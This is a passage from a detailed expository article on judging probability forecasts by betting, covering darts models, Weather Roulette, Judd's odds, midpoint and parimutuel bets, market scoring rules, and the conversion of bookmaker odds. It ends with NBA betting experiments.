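| Logistic | 42.7 | 50.2 | 62.1 | 46.9 | – | 201.9 |
| Total won | 109.8 | 93.0 | 133.4 | 87.3 | 77.8 | |

When each of the five models bet at the others' odds, the bettor made money in nineteen of the twenty pairings, so a "betting edge" over another model's odds is very weak evidence of accuracy. The only loss came when the null model bet at the Massey model's odds. The Massey model is the most accurate of the five, but it never earned the most. It earned the least of the four bettors at logistic regression's odds and at the null model's, where it made 19.2. Logistic regression, the least accurate model, came second at the null model's odds with 27.9. It earned the most at the odds of both simulations, although its lead was less than 0.01 at the adjusted simulation's odds.

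Splitting the profits at the null model's odds into their two parts shows why.

| Bettor | From disagreement | From accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted simulation | 37.4 | 5.6 | 43.1 |
| Logistic regression | 37.4 | −9.5 | 27.9 |
| Basic simulation | 19.6 | 6.6 | 26.2 |
| Massey | 7.4 | 11.8 | 19.2 |

The Massey model earns the most from accuracy, but its forecasts are close to the null model's, which leaves it little to bet on. It adds about 0.59 percentage points to an average player's forecast for each point of lead, compared with 0.5 in the null model. The typical gap between the two models' forecasts (the root mean squared difference) is about 8 percentage points. Logistic regression and the adjusted simulation make the most extreme forecasts of the five models, and their gap from the null model is about 17 points. Logistic regression is less accurate than the null model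 but still makes a profit of 27.9 from it, because its squared disagreement with the null model is about four times its deficit in accuracy.

The same thing happens at logistic regression's odds. The Massey model gets 21.3 from accuracy, more than any other bettor, and 21.4 from disagreement. The adjusted simulation gets 15.1 and 47.0. Ranking the models by total winnings would put the adjusted simulation well ahead of the Massey model, although the simulation is only third by Brier score.

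The amounts the models paid out as odds-setters are in the same order as their Brier scores. Disagreement counts against an odds-setter, and here the two most accurate models were also the closest to the others. The most accurate models won't always be the closest to the others. An odds-setter judged on her payouts also has a reason to misstate her forecast. Suppose the true probability is 0.60 and she knows Cleo will say 0.95. If she posts 0.60, she breaks even on average. If she posts 0.775, halfway between the truth and Cleo's forecast, Cleo buys 0.175 of a contract at 0.175 too much, and the odds-setter gains about 0.03 on average. In the darts study, the researchers fitted every model before the betting began, so no model could be adjusted this way.

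### Weather Roulette

The payment for disagreement comes from the stake rule and disappears if the bettor stakes differently. In Weather Roulette, a game described by Hagedorn and Smith, one forecasting system runs the casino and the other bets on five temperature categories, from well below normal to well above, that are equally common in past records. The casino offers fair odds based on its own probabilities, and the bettor spreads all her money over the categories in proportion to hers, as a Kelly bettor does. Her money is multiplied by her probability for the category that occurs, divided by the casino's probability for it. If the casino had given that category a probability of zero, it would owe her an infinite amount.

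If the two systems swap roles, the ratio inverts. If the bettor would have doubled her money at the casino's odds, the casino would have halved its money by betting at hers. The logarithms of the two ratios add up to zero, whereas the two darts profits add up to the squared gap. So a forecaster gains nothing just by disagreeing, the two systems cannot both come out ahead over the same series, and playing in one direction is enough.

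The bettor reinvests everything, so the ratios for successive days multiply. MacKay calls the log score natural because it gives the same result for independent events whether they are scored separately or together. Likewise, after two days in the casino the bettor has the same sum whether she bets day by day or spreads her money at the outset over the 25 possible pairs of categories. Hagedorn and Smith report the result as an effective daily interest rate, the constant rate that would have produced the final sum.

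Hagedorn and Smith tested two systems of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. One was an ensemble, which runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the other was a single run at higher resolution. Neither produces probabilities directly, so they placed a bell curve around each run, with a width fitted to five years of past forecasts. They kept a sixth year, from March 2006 to February 2007, for the betting. The forecasts covered 100 weather stations, mostly in Europe, from one to ten days ahead.

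In their first example, the ensemble bets on the temperature at London Heathrow three days ahead, for 28 days in May and June 2006. The casino uses climatology, which gives every category its historical frequency of 20%. One euro grows by about 62% a day, to €729,416. This growth requires only that the ensemble gave the category that occurred a probability of about 32%, as a geometric average, compared with 20% from climatology. If climatology had bet in the ensemble's casino, its money would have shrunk by about 38% a day. With forecasts for ten days ahead, the ensemble lost on about half of the days but still made money overall.

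Hagedorn and Smith warn that four weeks at one station cannot settle which system is better, so they repeated the game at all 100 stations. In spring 2006 the ensemble earned close to 90% a day against climatology at the shortest range, and it was still ahead at ten days. The high-resolution run did about as well at short range but could not beat climatology from day eight of the forecast. When the ensemble bet against the high-resolution run, they were about level for the first few forecast days, and the ensemble did better at longer ranges. A combination of the two beat the ensemble alone, especially at short range, and mixing in climatology helped at long range.

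The ranking also varied with the season and with what was being forecast. In autumn 2006 the high-resolution run did much better than the ensemble in the first few days. For air pressure at sea level, the ensemble did better only from the eighth day, but for wind speed it did better throughout.

Hagedorn and Smith also describe a variant, "two-house gaming", in which the bettor stakes the same sum every day. Her result is what she makes in the casino minus what the casino would make by betting against her. The same comparison produced a proper score in the darts study, but it does not here. In Hagedorn and Smith's example, Carl knows the true probabilities and Dave doesn't, yet Dave can take more money than Carl from a third player.

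Suppose the third player says 50% and the true probability is 90%. Carl says 90% and makes an average of 0.64 per unit staked, while Dave says 85% and makes about 0.70. On the one day in ten when the event does not happen, the third player's bet in Carl's house pays five times the stake, compared with 3.3 times in Dave's. On average, Dave's caution reduces the profit on his own bets by less than he saves on this payout. If both of them reinvest their winnings in the original game, Carl's money grows faster. Hagedorn and Smith therefore recommend the variant only to someone trying to beat a particular opponent.

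Terrado, Lledó and colleagues (2019) turned the game into a mobile app for wind-energy companies in *The Weather Roulette*. They used forecasts, issued on 1 November, of the coming winter's average wind speed at 2,023 wind farm sites for 33 past winters. The possible outcomes were above normal, normal and below normal, and climatology gave each a probability of one third. At a site in the southern United States, a bettor who followed the forecasts would have multiplied the initial stake about 66,000 times, an average gain of about 40% a winter. At a site in Greece, the bettor would have lost 99% of the stake. Even at the good sites, winnings varied from winter to winter, and climatology sometimes did better than the forecasts.

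The study also compared the winnings with the ranked probability skill score, a relative of the Brier score that gives credit for near misses. Only 473 of the 2,023 sites had a positive score. Some sites with a score between 0 and 0.15 made money and others lost it. Winnings in Weather Roulette follow the log score, so a forecast can beat climatology on another proper score and still lose money. Terrado and colleagues add that no company should expect the returns shown in the app, since nobody reinvests everything this way.

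### Odds that do not sum to 1

In both games the odds-setter must accept any bet at the probability it states. If its model is even slightly wrong, a better-informed bettor who reinvests her winnings will almost surely bankrupt it eventually. Judd (2018), in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, argues that a forecaster who is unsure of the model should not offer fair odds, but odds whose implied probabilities sum to more than 1, by the smallest amount that keeps the forecaster from expecting to go bankrupt. Bookmakers also offer such odds, but to make a profit. Judd's forecaster aims only to break even against someone who knows the true probabilities, and the excess over 1 measures the forecaster's doubt about the model.

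Judd explains the doubt with an urn of red and black balls. If the forecaster knows the share of red balls, only the color of the drawn ball is uncertain, and a probability describes that fully. If she has to estimate the share from past draws, the estimate is uncertain too, and a single probability doesn't show this. Her assumption that each draw is random could also be wrong, for example because nobody stirred the urn. Judd's calculations account for the uncertain estimate but not for doubts about the assumption.

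The forecaster knows the bettor's staking rule but does not see the bets. If she saw them, she could learn from them and start to act like a bookmaker, shading her prices towards the customers, as in the example with Cleo. If the bettor spreads her whole wealth over the outcomes each time, as in Weather Roulette, the forecaster's solution is to multiply her average estimate of each probability by the same factor. The logarithm of that factor is the growth rate that a fully informed bettor could expect at fair odds, averaged over all the true probabilities that the forecaster considers possible.

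Suppose she began with no idea of the chance of rain and has since seen rain on three days out of ten. Her average estimate is 4/12, or 0.333, and Judd's formula gives implied probabilities of 0.347 for rain and 0.694 for no rain, which sum to 1.040. After 30 wet days out of 100, the sum is only 1.005. The excess over 1 is roughly inversely proportional to the number of past observations. If the bettor instead places small bets of a fixed size, she puts everything on the most underpriced outcome. The excess then has to be larger, and it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

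For users of the forecast, these odds work like insurance premiums. A fruit grower who would lose £1,000 in a frost can bet £1,000 times the implied probability of frost. Her total loss is then the amount of the bet, whether or not the frost comes. If the forecaster is less sure of the model, the premium goes up.

Buying and selling no longer happen at the same price, which is a drawback for comparing forecasters. In the example with ten days of data, buying a rain contract costs 0.347, and betting against rain is the same as selling one at 0.306. Another forecaster who puts the chance of rain between those numbers would not expect to profit from either bet. The two darts identities also fail, because they require the same price for buying and selling.

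Judd tested the odds on forecasts of whether the temperature at Heathrow would fall by more than 3 °C, for the first half of 2005. The challenger betting against these odds had something close to hindsight, because her probabilities came from the weather model's own record of the temperature, accurate to about 1.1 °C. A perfect result for the odds-setter would be a total payout of zero. With fixed-size bets three days ahead, the challenger won 14.9 units from odds that assumed a bell curve, 117 from odds based on counting ensemble runs, and 233 from ordinary probabilities with a floor of 0.1. Without the floor, her winnings on events forecast as nearly impossible were extremely large.

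At ten days ahead the three totals were 130, 147 and 325, so Judd's odds reduced the losses but did not remove them. When the challenger reinvested her winnings, she multiplied her wealth by about 10²³ at that range, even against the better of Judd's two methods. Judd attributes this to the assumption that the ensemble covers what can happen. In one forecast, every run in the ensemble missed the actual temperature for more than a day.

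An odds-setter can also lose to people who have no better information than it does. In *Laplace's Demon and His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg and colleagues simulate a casino that takes bets on the state of a pond, which follows a simple chaotic equation. The casino's model differs slightly from the true equation. Nine customers start with £1,000 each and bet a tenth of their wealth every round. The first always bets on every outcome that the casino considers more than 50% likely, the second on those between 25% and 50%, and so on down to the least likely. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money. The researchers repeated the game from 2,048 starting points with a casino that had £1 million. Most of these casinos went bust within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40.

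The casino loses because its model gives tiny probabilities to some outcomes that are likely, so it pays enormous odds on them. Frigg and colleagues shorten the odds by setting a minimum implied probability. With a minimum of 0.05, only two customers still made money. With 0.1 it was one, and with 0.2 there were none. The minimum the casino needs is a measure of how inadequate its model is, much like Judd's excess. The simulation covers a single system with a known flaw. The researchers argue that the problem is general for models of this kind, but they say they have plausibility arguments and no proof.

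Frigg and colleagues argue that the casino may still go bankrupt if the forecaster divides shortened odds by their total to get ordinary probabilities. They also argue against averaging over many possible models instead of trusting one, because nobody can list all the possible models or say how much weight each deserves, and the average would still be inaccurate. Judd's calculation supports the last point in a simple case. The forecaster's estimate there is already an average over every possible chance of rain, yet an informed bettor would still expect to profit from it at fair odds.

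## Odds set jointly by the competing forecasters

In the darts tournament and in Weather Roulette, one forecaster sets the price. Forecasters can also set it together by using the midpoint between their probabilities, trading until purchases equal sales, or paying into a pot that the winners share. Under some of these rules, a third forecaster can change the ranking of the other two.

### Trading at the midpoint

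Suppose two forecasters trade at the midpoint of their probabilities, (*a* + *b*)/2, and the one who says *b* buys 2(*b* − *a*) contracts from the other, or sells if that number is negative. The profit on *b* is

2(*b* − *a*)(*y* − (*a* + *b*)/2) = (*y* − *a*)² − (*y* − *b*)²

which is the other forecaster's Brier score on the event minus *b*'s own. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the payment for disagreeing disappears.

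If Ada says 30% and Ben says 60%, Ben buys 0.6 of a contract from Ada at a price of 0.45 per contract. His profit is Ada's squared error minus his own, so he gains 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 if it rains and loses 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27 if it stays dry. By their own forecasts, each expects to gain 0.09, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Over the 100 days Ben takes 6.0 from Ada. Cleo takes only 1.1, compared with 10.2 at Ada's prices.

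*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* calls a trade at this price a gentleman's bet. If both forecasters are right on average, the one with the smaller error variance gains in proportion to the difference between the variances, even if their errors are correlated. A footnote raises the question of whether a forecaster would do better to misstate a probability. With a stake of one contract, he would, since Ben could say 31% and buy at 0.305 instead of 0.45. When the stake is proportional to the gap between the forecasts, saying 31% also shrinks his purchase to almost nothing, and his expected profit is highest if he says what he believes.

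*Even Odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same bet by starting from two requirements, that neither person expects to gain by lying and that both expect the same profit, and then solving for the stakes. In its example, one person is 99% sure of a claim, the other gives it 67%, and each will risk up to $25. The believer puts up $13.28 and the sceptic $2.72, which is a price of 0.83. Each expects to gain $2.56.

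Only $16 of the available $50 is at stake, and a reader who tried the method reported that people disliked how small the bets were. Scaling up the stakes until someone reaches the limit would spoil the incentive to be honest. Suppose one person gives a claim 50%, the other gives it 10%, and the limit is $1. With the stakes scaled up, the first person expects to gain 29 cents by honestly saying 50% and 41 cents by saying 20%.

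### Midpoint bets in a group

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) extends the midpoint bet to any number of people. Each person submits a probability and a wager, and every pair bets at the midpoint of their two forecasts, with stakes scaled so that nobody can lose more than she wagered. If everyone wagers £1, each person's profit is the group's average Brier score minus her own. Over the 100 days, Ben gains £3.63, Cleo loses £1.27 and Ada loses £2.37.

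On a day when the three say 30%, 60% and 95%, Ben buys from Ada at 0.45 and sells to Cleo at 0.775. He makes about 0.06 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't, and would make the same profit if his 60% were a guess. A forecaster can therefore profit on a single day just because his forecast lies between two others.

Kilgour and Gerchak's older rule, from 2004, pays each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others. This gives a good forecaster a reason to enter twice. Ben would make 5.45 under one name and 7.27 under two. In the scheme of Lambert and colleagues, he gets the same total whether he puts his £1 under one name or splits it between several. They prove that this is essentially the only scheme that has this property, treats everyone alike, depends only on each person's share of the money, and pays a forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the truth and the further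 her rivals' are from it. The proof assumes that people don't revise their beliefs when they see what others bet.

### Moving a shared price

Midpoint bets need an opponent, but *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposed a market that works even with a single trader. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. With the Brier score, moving the price from *a* to *b* earns (*y* − *a*)² − (*y* − *b*)², the same as the midpoint bet. In effect, the trader buys at a steadily rising price, which also stopped the gap stake from rewarding Cleo's exaggeration.

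A sponsor covers the difference between what the traders win and lose. Suppose the sponsor sets the opening price for rain at 0.50, then Ada moves it to 0.30, Ben to 0.60 and Cleo to 0.95. If it rains, under the Brier score Ada loses 0.24, Ben gains 0.33 and Cleo gains 0.16. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement in score from 0.50 to 0.95, which is about 0.25 however many people traded in between. With an opening price of 0.50, the sponsor can never lose more than 0.25 under the Brier score or 0.69 under the log score.

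A forecaster who moves once does best to state her true belief, but her profit depends on the odds she changes as well as on her forecast. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%. If Ada moves first and Cleo follows, Ada's expected loss is 0.08 and Cleo's is 0.03. If Cleo moves first, her expected loss is 0.11, and Ada has an expected gain of 0.03 from correcting her. Comparing forecasters by profit is therefore fair only if they take turns going first.

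### The clearing price among Kelly bettors

Forecasters who use Kelly stakes can also trade directly with each other, at the price where purchases equal sales. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* proves that in a single round this price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. If Ada, Ben and Cleo each have £100 and their probabilities on one of the risky days are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, the price is (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.95)/3, or about 0.617.

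| Forecaster | Forecast | Bet | Wealth if it rains | Wealth if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | £51.35 against rain | £48.65 | £182.61 |
| Ben | 60% | £2.70 against rain | £97.30 | £104.35 |
| Cleo | 95% | £86.96 on rain | £154.05 | £13.04 |

Ben thinks rain is likely but bets slightly against it because its price is above his forecast. As in Weather Roulette, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, divided by that outcome's price. The bettors' total wealth stays at £300.

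Bayes' rule also gives the new shares of the £300. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that Ada, Ben and Cleo are equally likely to be the one with the right probabilities. After rain, the observer should give them weights in proportion to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, which are 16%, 32% and 51%. If the three make the same forecasts the next day, the price will be about 0.73, because Cleo now has more money.

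Each day, the ratio of two bettors' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The price cancels out, so if they began with equal wealth, the one who ends up richer has the better total log score. After the 100 days, Ben has practically all of the £300, Ada has about a hundredth of a penny, and Cleo has about a two-thousandth of what Ada has, although the Brier score put Cleo ahead of Ada. If the bettors start with unequal wealth, the final ranking partly reflects who was richer at the start, but Cleo would have needed to start with about 2,000 times Ada's money to finish level with her.

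Because money moves to the better forecasters, the price improves even if nobody changes her mind. In a simulation in the same paper, 100 bettors held fixed beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, bettors with beliefs near two thirds held most of the money. The paper also shows that the market's total log score is never worse than any bettor's by more than the logarithm of 1 divided by her starting share of the money. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, who start with equal shares, that limit is log 3, or about 1.1. Over the 100 days the market price scores −47.5 in total, compared with −46.4 for Ben and −61.1 for Ada. Beuoy extends the clearing price to bettors who revise their forecasts while they still hold earlier bets.

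### Earthquake forecasts and the shared pot

Seismologists divide a region into bins, each covering a small area and a range of magnitudes, and use models to forecast the probability of an earthquake in each. In 2010 the statistician Jiancang Zhuang proposed scoring a model by its winnings against a reference model that acts as the house. For each bin, the model bets one unit as in Weather Roulette, at fair odds based on the reference model's earthquake probability *a*. If the model's own probability is *b*, its profit is *b*/*a* − 1 if there is an earthquake and (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) − 1 if there isn't.

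Zechar and Zhuang (2014), in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, describe two problems with this score. If a model gives an earthquake a 20% chance, the house gives it 50% and the earthquake happens, the model loses 0.6, but if they swap roles, the other model gains 1.5. Over many bins, each model can profit at the other's odds, as the darts models did. A single long shot can also dominate the total. In an earlier test of one earthquake-prediction algorithm, they had found that its success was no longer statistically significant without a few contentious predictions to which the reference model gave very small probabilities.

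Their remedy comes from parimutuel betting, the system at racetracks in which all stakes go into a pot and the winners share it in proportion to what they staked. For each bin, each of *k* models pays one unit into the pot, staking its forecast probability *b* on an earthquake and 1 − *b* on no earthquake. The model's profit is *b*/*m* − 1 if there is an earthquake and (1 − *b*)/(1 − *m*) − 1 if there isn't, where *m* is the average of the *k* forecasts. A model can win at most *k* − 1 units in a bin.

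This is the same bet as one round of Kelly trading with equal wealth. With £1 each, Ada would lose £0.51, Ben would lose £0.03 and Cleo would gain £0.54 on a rainy day under either rule. The seismologists give every model a new unit to bet in each bin and add up the profits, whereas the Kelly bettors reinvest theirs.

Zechar and Zhuang applied the score to a five-year contest, ending in 2010, to forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above in California. There were 314,962 bins and 31 earthquakes. A model by Ebel and colleagues had the highest winnings in the bins where earthquakes occurred but lost money overall, because it had forecast too many earthquakes everywhere. In the same class of forecasts, models by Holliday's and Helmstetter's teams came first and second. A comparison based on a relative of the log score had reversed their order, and neither comparison found a statistically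 significant difference.

### How a shared pot can favour the wrong forecast

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that the parimutuel score is proper only when two forecasts compete directly. The expected lead of a forecaster who says *b* over one who says *a* is

(*b* − *a*)(*p* − *m*)/(*m*(1 − *m*))

With two forecasters, the average forecast *m* is midway between them, so the one closer to the true probability *p* earns more on average. With three or more, *m* need not be midway between any two of them. If *m* is below *p*, a higher forecast earns more on average than a lower one, even if the lower one is exactly right.

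On the 40 risky days, when the true frequency is 60%, Ada's forecast of 30% brings the average forecast to 61.7%, and Ben finishes ahead of Cleo. If Ada forecasts 20% instead, the average falls to 58.3% and Cleo's forecast of 95% beats Ben's 60%. Adding entrants widens the range of wrong forecasts that can beat a correct one. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and a forecaster's rivals give an average forecast of half that, though one of them is exactly right. With two rivals, she can beat the one who is right with any forecast between 0.001 and 0.002. With 19 rivals, the range extends to about 0.0105.

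Betting in pairs does not help if each model bets only against the same reference and the researcher then ranks the models by their winnings. For example, if the reference forecast is 0.004 and the true probability is 0.001, a perfect forecast earns 0.00090 per bin on average, but a forecast of zero earns 0.00100.

Serafini and colleagues worked out how often such errors would occur in a contest with 10,000 bins. One model gave every bin a probability of 0.001, another gave a third of that, and the reference gave 0.005. For each possible number of earthquakes, they calculated a confidence interval for the difference in score and declared a winner only if the interval excluded zero. The table gives the chance of each result if 0.001 is the true probability.

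| Score | No winner | Right model wins | Wrong model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| Parimutuel, the two models against each other | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| Parimutuel, each model against the reference | 67% | under 0.01% | 33% |

If the probability of 0.001 is correct, about ten earthquakes are likely. With the reference model, the researchers would need more than 24 earthquakes to declare the right model the winner and fewer than 9 to declare the wrong one. If the lower forecast is correct, the reference version picks it 99% of the time, compared with 15% for the Brier score. It does so only because the reference is far too high and most bins have no earthquake, which biases it towards low forecasts.

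Serafini and colleagues then treated a real five-year forecast for Italy, with 8,993 map cells, as the truth. They entered it in a three-way pot against a rescaled copy of itself and a reference forecast five times too high. Every copy that understated the risk had a higher expected profit than the true forecast. They warn that choosing a model this way could lead to missed alarms, or to false alarms if the other entrants' forecasts are too low.

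The pot has two advantages. A model can skip any bin, which helps when some models cover only southern California, and one surprising earthquake cannot ruin a forecast as it can under the log score. Serafini and colleagues object that models that skip different bins bet against different opponents, and so at different odds. They propose comparing average Brier scores instead, even for models that cover different bins. But a model that covers only quiet areas will have a good average Brier score without much skill. MacKay argues that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

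### Whether rivals change the ranking

We can test the shared bets by changing what Ada does and seeing how this affects Ben and Cleo, whose forecasts stay the same for all 100 days.

| Rule | Ada says 30% | Ada says 20% on the risky days | Ada doesn't take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint bets, £1 wagers: Ben's lead over Cleo | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Kelly clearing price: Ben's wealth as a multiple of Cleo's | 4.6 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.6 billion |
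| Parimutuel pot, profits added up: Ben's lead over Cleo | 0.99 | −0.96 | 14.05 |

Ada affects how much Ben wins under every rule, but only in the pot does she affect whether he beats Cleo.

The Kelly result depends on every bettor taking the price as given. In a small group, a bettor's own forecast moves the price, and she can allow for this. Suppose Ben believes 60% and has two equally wealthy rivals who both say 30%. His own expected log wealth grows fastest if he says about 52%, because saying 60% drives up the price he pays. With 19 such rivals he would say about 58%. In *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (2007), Johnstone studied a contest of this kind, in which forecasters bet among themselves and each tries to ruin the others in the long run. The resulting score is not proper. Under realistic conditions, though, the contest has an equilibrium (a set of forecasts where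 nobody gains by changing hers while the others keep theirs) in which everyone is nearly honest.

With fractional Kelly stakes, the ranking of two bettors can also depend on who else is betting. At half Kelly, a bettor acts on the average of her forecast and the price, so the price no longer cancels out of the ratio of two bettors' wealth. If the true chance of rain is 60% and Ben and Cleo trade only with each other from equal wealth, the price is 0.775 and Ben does better. If Ada joins them with so much money that the price stays close to her forecast of 30%, Ben acts on about 45% and Cleo on about 62.5%, so Cleo's wealth grows faster even though Ben's forecast is exactly right.

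## Odds taken from a bookmaker or an exchange

When competitors set the odds, a new entrant can change the prices and, under some rules, the ranking of the others. Many published tests avoid this by taking the price from a bookmaker or an exchange, which gives every forecaster the same odds. The bettor then has to win back the margin before she makes any money. She can also skip most of the matches, which lets her profit with forecasts that are worse than the market's.

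### Turning odds into probabilities

Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.50 on the home side in a football match, 4.20 on a draw and 6.50 on the away side. The implied probabilities are 66.7%, 23.8% and 15.4%, which add up to 105.9%. A customer who bet £66.67 on the home side, £23.81 on the draw and £15.38 on the away side would stake £105.86 and collect about £100 whatever the result, a loss of 5.5%.

To score these odds as a forecast, researchers usually divide each implied probability by the total, as in the first section. This is called proportional scaling. Hegarty and Whelan (2024) show in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets* that it is exactly right if the bookmaker expects every bet on the match to pay back the same share of the stake. If a £1 bet at odds *O* on an outcome with probability *p* pays back £*k* on average, then *Op* = *k*, so *p* = *k*/*O*.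 The probabilities must add up to 1, so *k* is 1 divided by the total of the implied probabilities, or 0.945 in this match.

They tested this assumption on the average odds for 84,230 European football matches and 55,988 tennis matches. In football, the line that best fitted the results was

actual frequency = 1.075 × scaled probability − 0.025

so outcomes with a scaled probability below one third happened less often than it implied, and likelier outcomes happened more often. The slope in tennis was 1.066. This is the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per pound than bets on likely ones. Some earlier researchers had used the raw implied probabilities instead of the scaled ones. With that method, the same football data give a slope of 1.009, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the bias disappears from view.

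Another conversion allows for the bias. The economist Hyun Song Shin explained it in the early 1990s by the bookmaker's fear of insiders. Bartlett and O’Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, summarise his model, in which a bookmaker who has no inside information shades the odds to protect himself from customers who do. An insider who already knows the result costs him most when the winner is a long shot, because the payout is largest, so he shortens the odds on long shots the most. If π is an outcome's implied probability, Π is the total over all outcomes and *z* is the share of money that comes from insiders, the model gives

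π²/Π = *zp* + (1 − *z*)*p*²

The researcher solves this for each *p* and picks the *z* that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this match *z* is about 3%. With only two outcomes, Shin's method takes the same amount off each. Scaling the tennis odds of 1.60 and 2.40 from the first section gives 60% and 40%, and Shin's method gives 60.4% and 39.6%.

| Outcome | Odds | Implied | Proportional scaling | Shin's method | Hegarty and Whelan's football line |
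|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.50 | 66.7% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Draw | 4.20 | 23.8% | 22.5% | 22.0% | 21.7% |
| Away win | 6.50 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 13.7% | 13.1% |

If the last column is right, a £1 bet returns an average of 97.8p on the home side and 85.3p on the away side.

Some testers remove the margin and let models bet at the resulting fair odds. The choice of conversion can then create profits that nobody could have made. With proportional scaling, a model could sell the away win at 14.5% when the true chance is 13.1% and earn 1.4p per contract on average, but no bookmaker offers that bet. At the quoted odds, the bias is too small to exploit on its own, since even the shortest 1% of odds paid back only 99.7p per £1 in football and 98.5p in tennis.

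### Average odds and the best odds

Bookmakers offer slightly different odds, and a bettor with many accounts can take the best price for each outcome. Suppose the best odds on the same match are 1.55, 4.50 and 7.20, each from a different bookmaker. The implied probabilities then add up to 100.6%, so the margin has nearly vanished. If the home side's true chance is 65.2%, backing it loses 2.2% on average at 1.50 and gains 1.1% at 1.55. A model that only backed favourites could therefore go from a loss to a profit when the researcher switched to another column of the odds file.

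Hegarty and Whelan doubt that the best odds are useful for judging real strategies. Bookmakers often post them as loss leaders to attract new customers and limit how much anyone can stake. They may also close the accounts of people who regularly take the best price. Average odds are closer to what bettors actually get.

The margin also varies between events. It is smaller for the English Premier League than for the top divisions of other countries, and smaller at Grand Slam tennis tournaments than at others. Returns from different leagues or tours are therefore not directly comparable.

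### Why a less accurate model can still profit

Hubáček and Šír start by noting that the bookmaker must price every match, while the bettor bets after seeing the price and only has to be on the right side of it. With one-contract stakes and no margin, she is on the right side when her forecast *b* and the true probability *p* are both above the market price *m* or both below it.

Hubáček and Šír first consider the case where *p*, *m* and *b* are independent random numbers, so the bookmaker and the bettor are equally ignorant. The three numbers can fall in six orders, all equally likely, and the bettor is on the profitable side in four of them. If the two swapped places, the bookmaker's model would have the same two-to-one advantage.

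Real prices are much better than random, so profit depends on how the bettor's errors are related to the market's. Suppose the true probability is always 60%, and the market's probability is 55% half the time and 65% the other half. The table gives the average profit per contract for three bettors, one with smaller errors than the market, one with errors of the same size and one with errors twice as large.

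| Bettor's forecasts | Errors always in the same direction as the market's | Errors unrelated | Errors always in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5% or 62.5% | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 55% or 65% | 0 | +0.025 | +0.05 |
| 50% or 70% | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |

The third bettor is the least accurate. If she leans the same way as the market, she sells at 55% and buys at 65%, and loses every time. If she leans the other way, she makes 0.05, the same as someone who knows the true probability. Hubáček and Šír prove this last result for any bettor whose forecasts are right on average and whose errors are perfectly negatively correlated with the market's. They add that the advice to lean away from the market applies to bettors who are less accurate than the market. A more accurate bettor already makes money, and may make less by leaning away.

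Their proof assumes that the prices scatter evenly around the true probability, as they do in the table. But if events at every price happen as often as the price implies, a bettor can profit only if her forecast contains information that the price leaves out. A forecast can contain such information and still be poor. Suppose the market prices 100 matches at 50%, and the true chance is 60% in half of them and 40% in the rest. A model that can tell the two groups apart but gives them chances of 90% and 10% has an average Brier score of 0.33, against 0.25 for the market. Betting on its forecasts still makes an average of 0.10 per contract. This profit is evidence that the model adds information to the price, but not that it is more accurate than the price.

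The advantage disappears with full Kelly stakes, because expected log growth then depends only on how the bettor's log score compares with the market's. In one of Hubáček and Šír's examples, a home win has a true probability of 50%, but the market's estimate is 30% and the bettor's is 70%. The two estimates are equally wrong, so a full Kelly bettor's expected log growth is zero, although a £1 stake on the home win has an expected return of 67%. At half Kelly, the expected log growth is +0.087 per bet, or 0.038 in the base-10 logarithms that Hubáček and Šír use.

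### Training a model to disagree

Hubáček and Šír then changed what a model learns. A model normally learns by minimising its Brier score on past matches. They subtracted a reward for being far from the market, so that for each match the model minimises

(*b* − *y*)² − γ(*b* − *m*)²

where *y* is the result and γ sets the strength of the reward. At γ = 0 this is the Brier score. At γ = 1 it equals the market's Brier score minus twice the profit from gap stakes, by the identity in the section on stakes. The model cannot change the market's score, so at that setting it is learning to maximise gap-stake profit, which rewards exaggeration without limit.

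They tested this on the NBA. A neural network took as input basic statistics for each team's ten most-used players. It learned from earlier seasons and bet on the next, covering 9,093 games from 2006 to 2014. The margin was about 4.5% for the seasons before 2010, for which they combined odds from several bookmakers, and 2.5% from 2010, for which they used one low-margin bookmaker. The table shows the version that did not use the odds as an input.

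| γ | Winners picked correctly | Profit with equal stakes | Profit with Sharpe stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.12% | +0.38% |
| 0.2 | 67.5% | −3.31% | +1.05% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.73% | +1.74% |
| 0.6 | 66.2% | −0.61% | +1.32% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.39% | +1.10% |
| 1 | 61.3% | −2.59% | −1.92% |

Sharpe stakes divide the money among the available games to maximise expected profit relative to its standard deviation, both calculated from the model's own forecasts. The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of games, a higher share than any version of the network picked correctly. A second version, which was given the odds, picked more winners but made slightly less money, with a best result of +1.49%.

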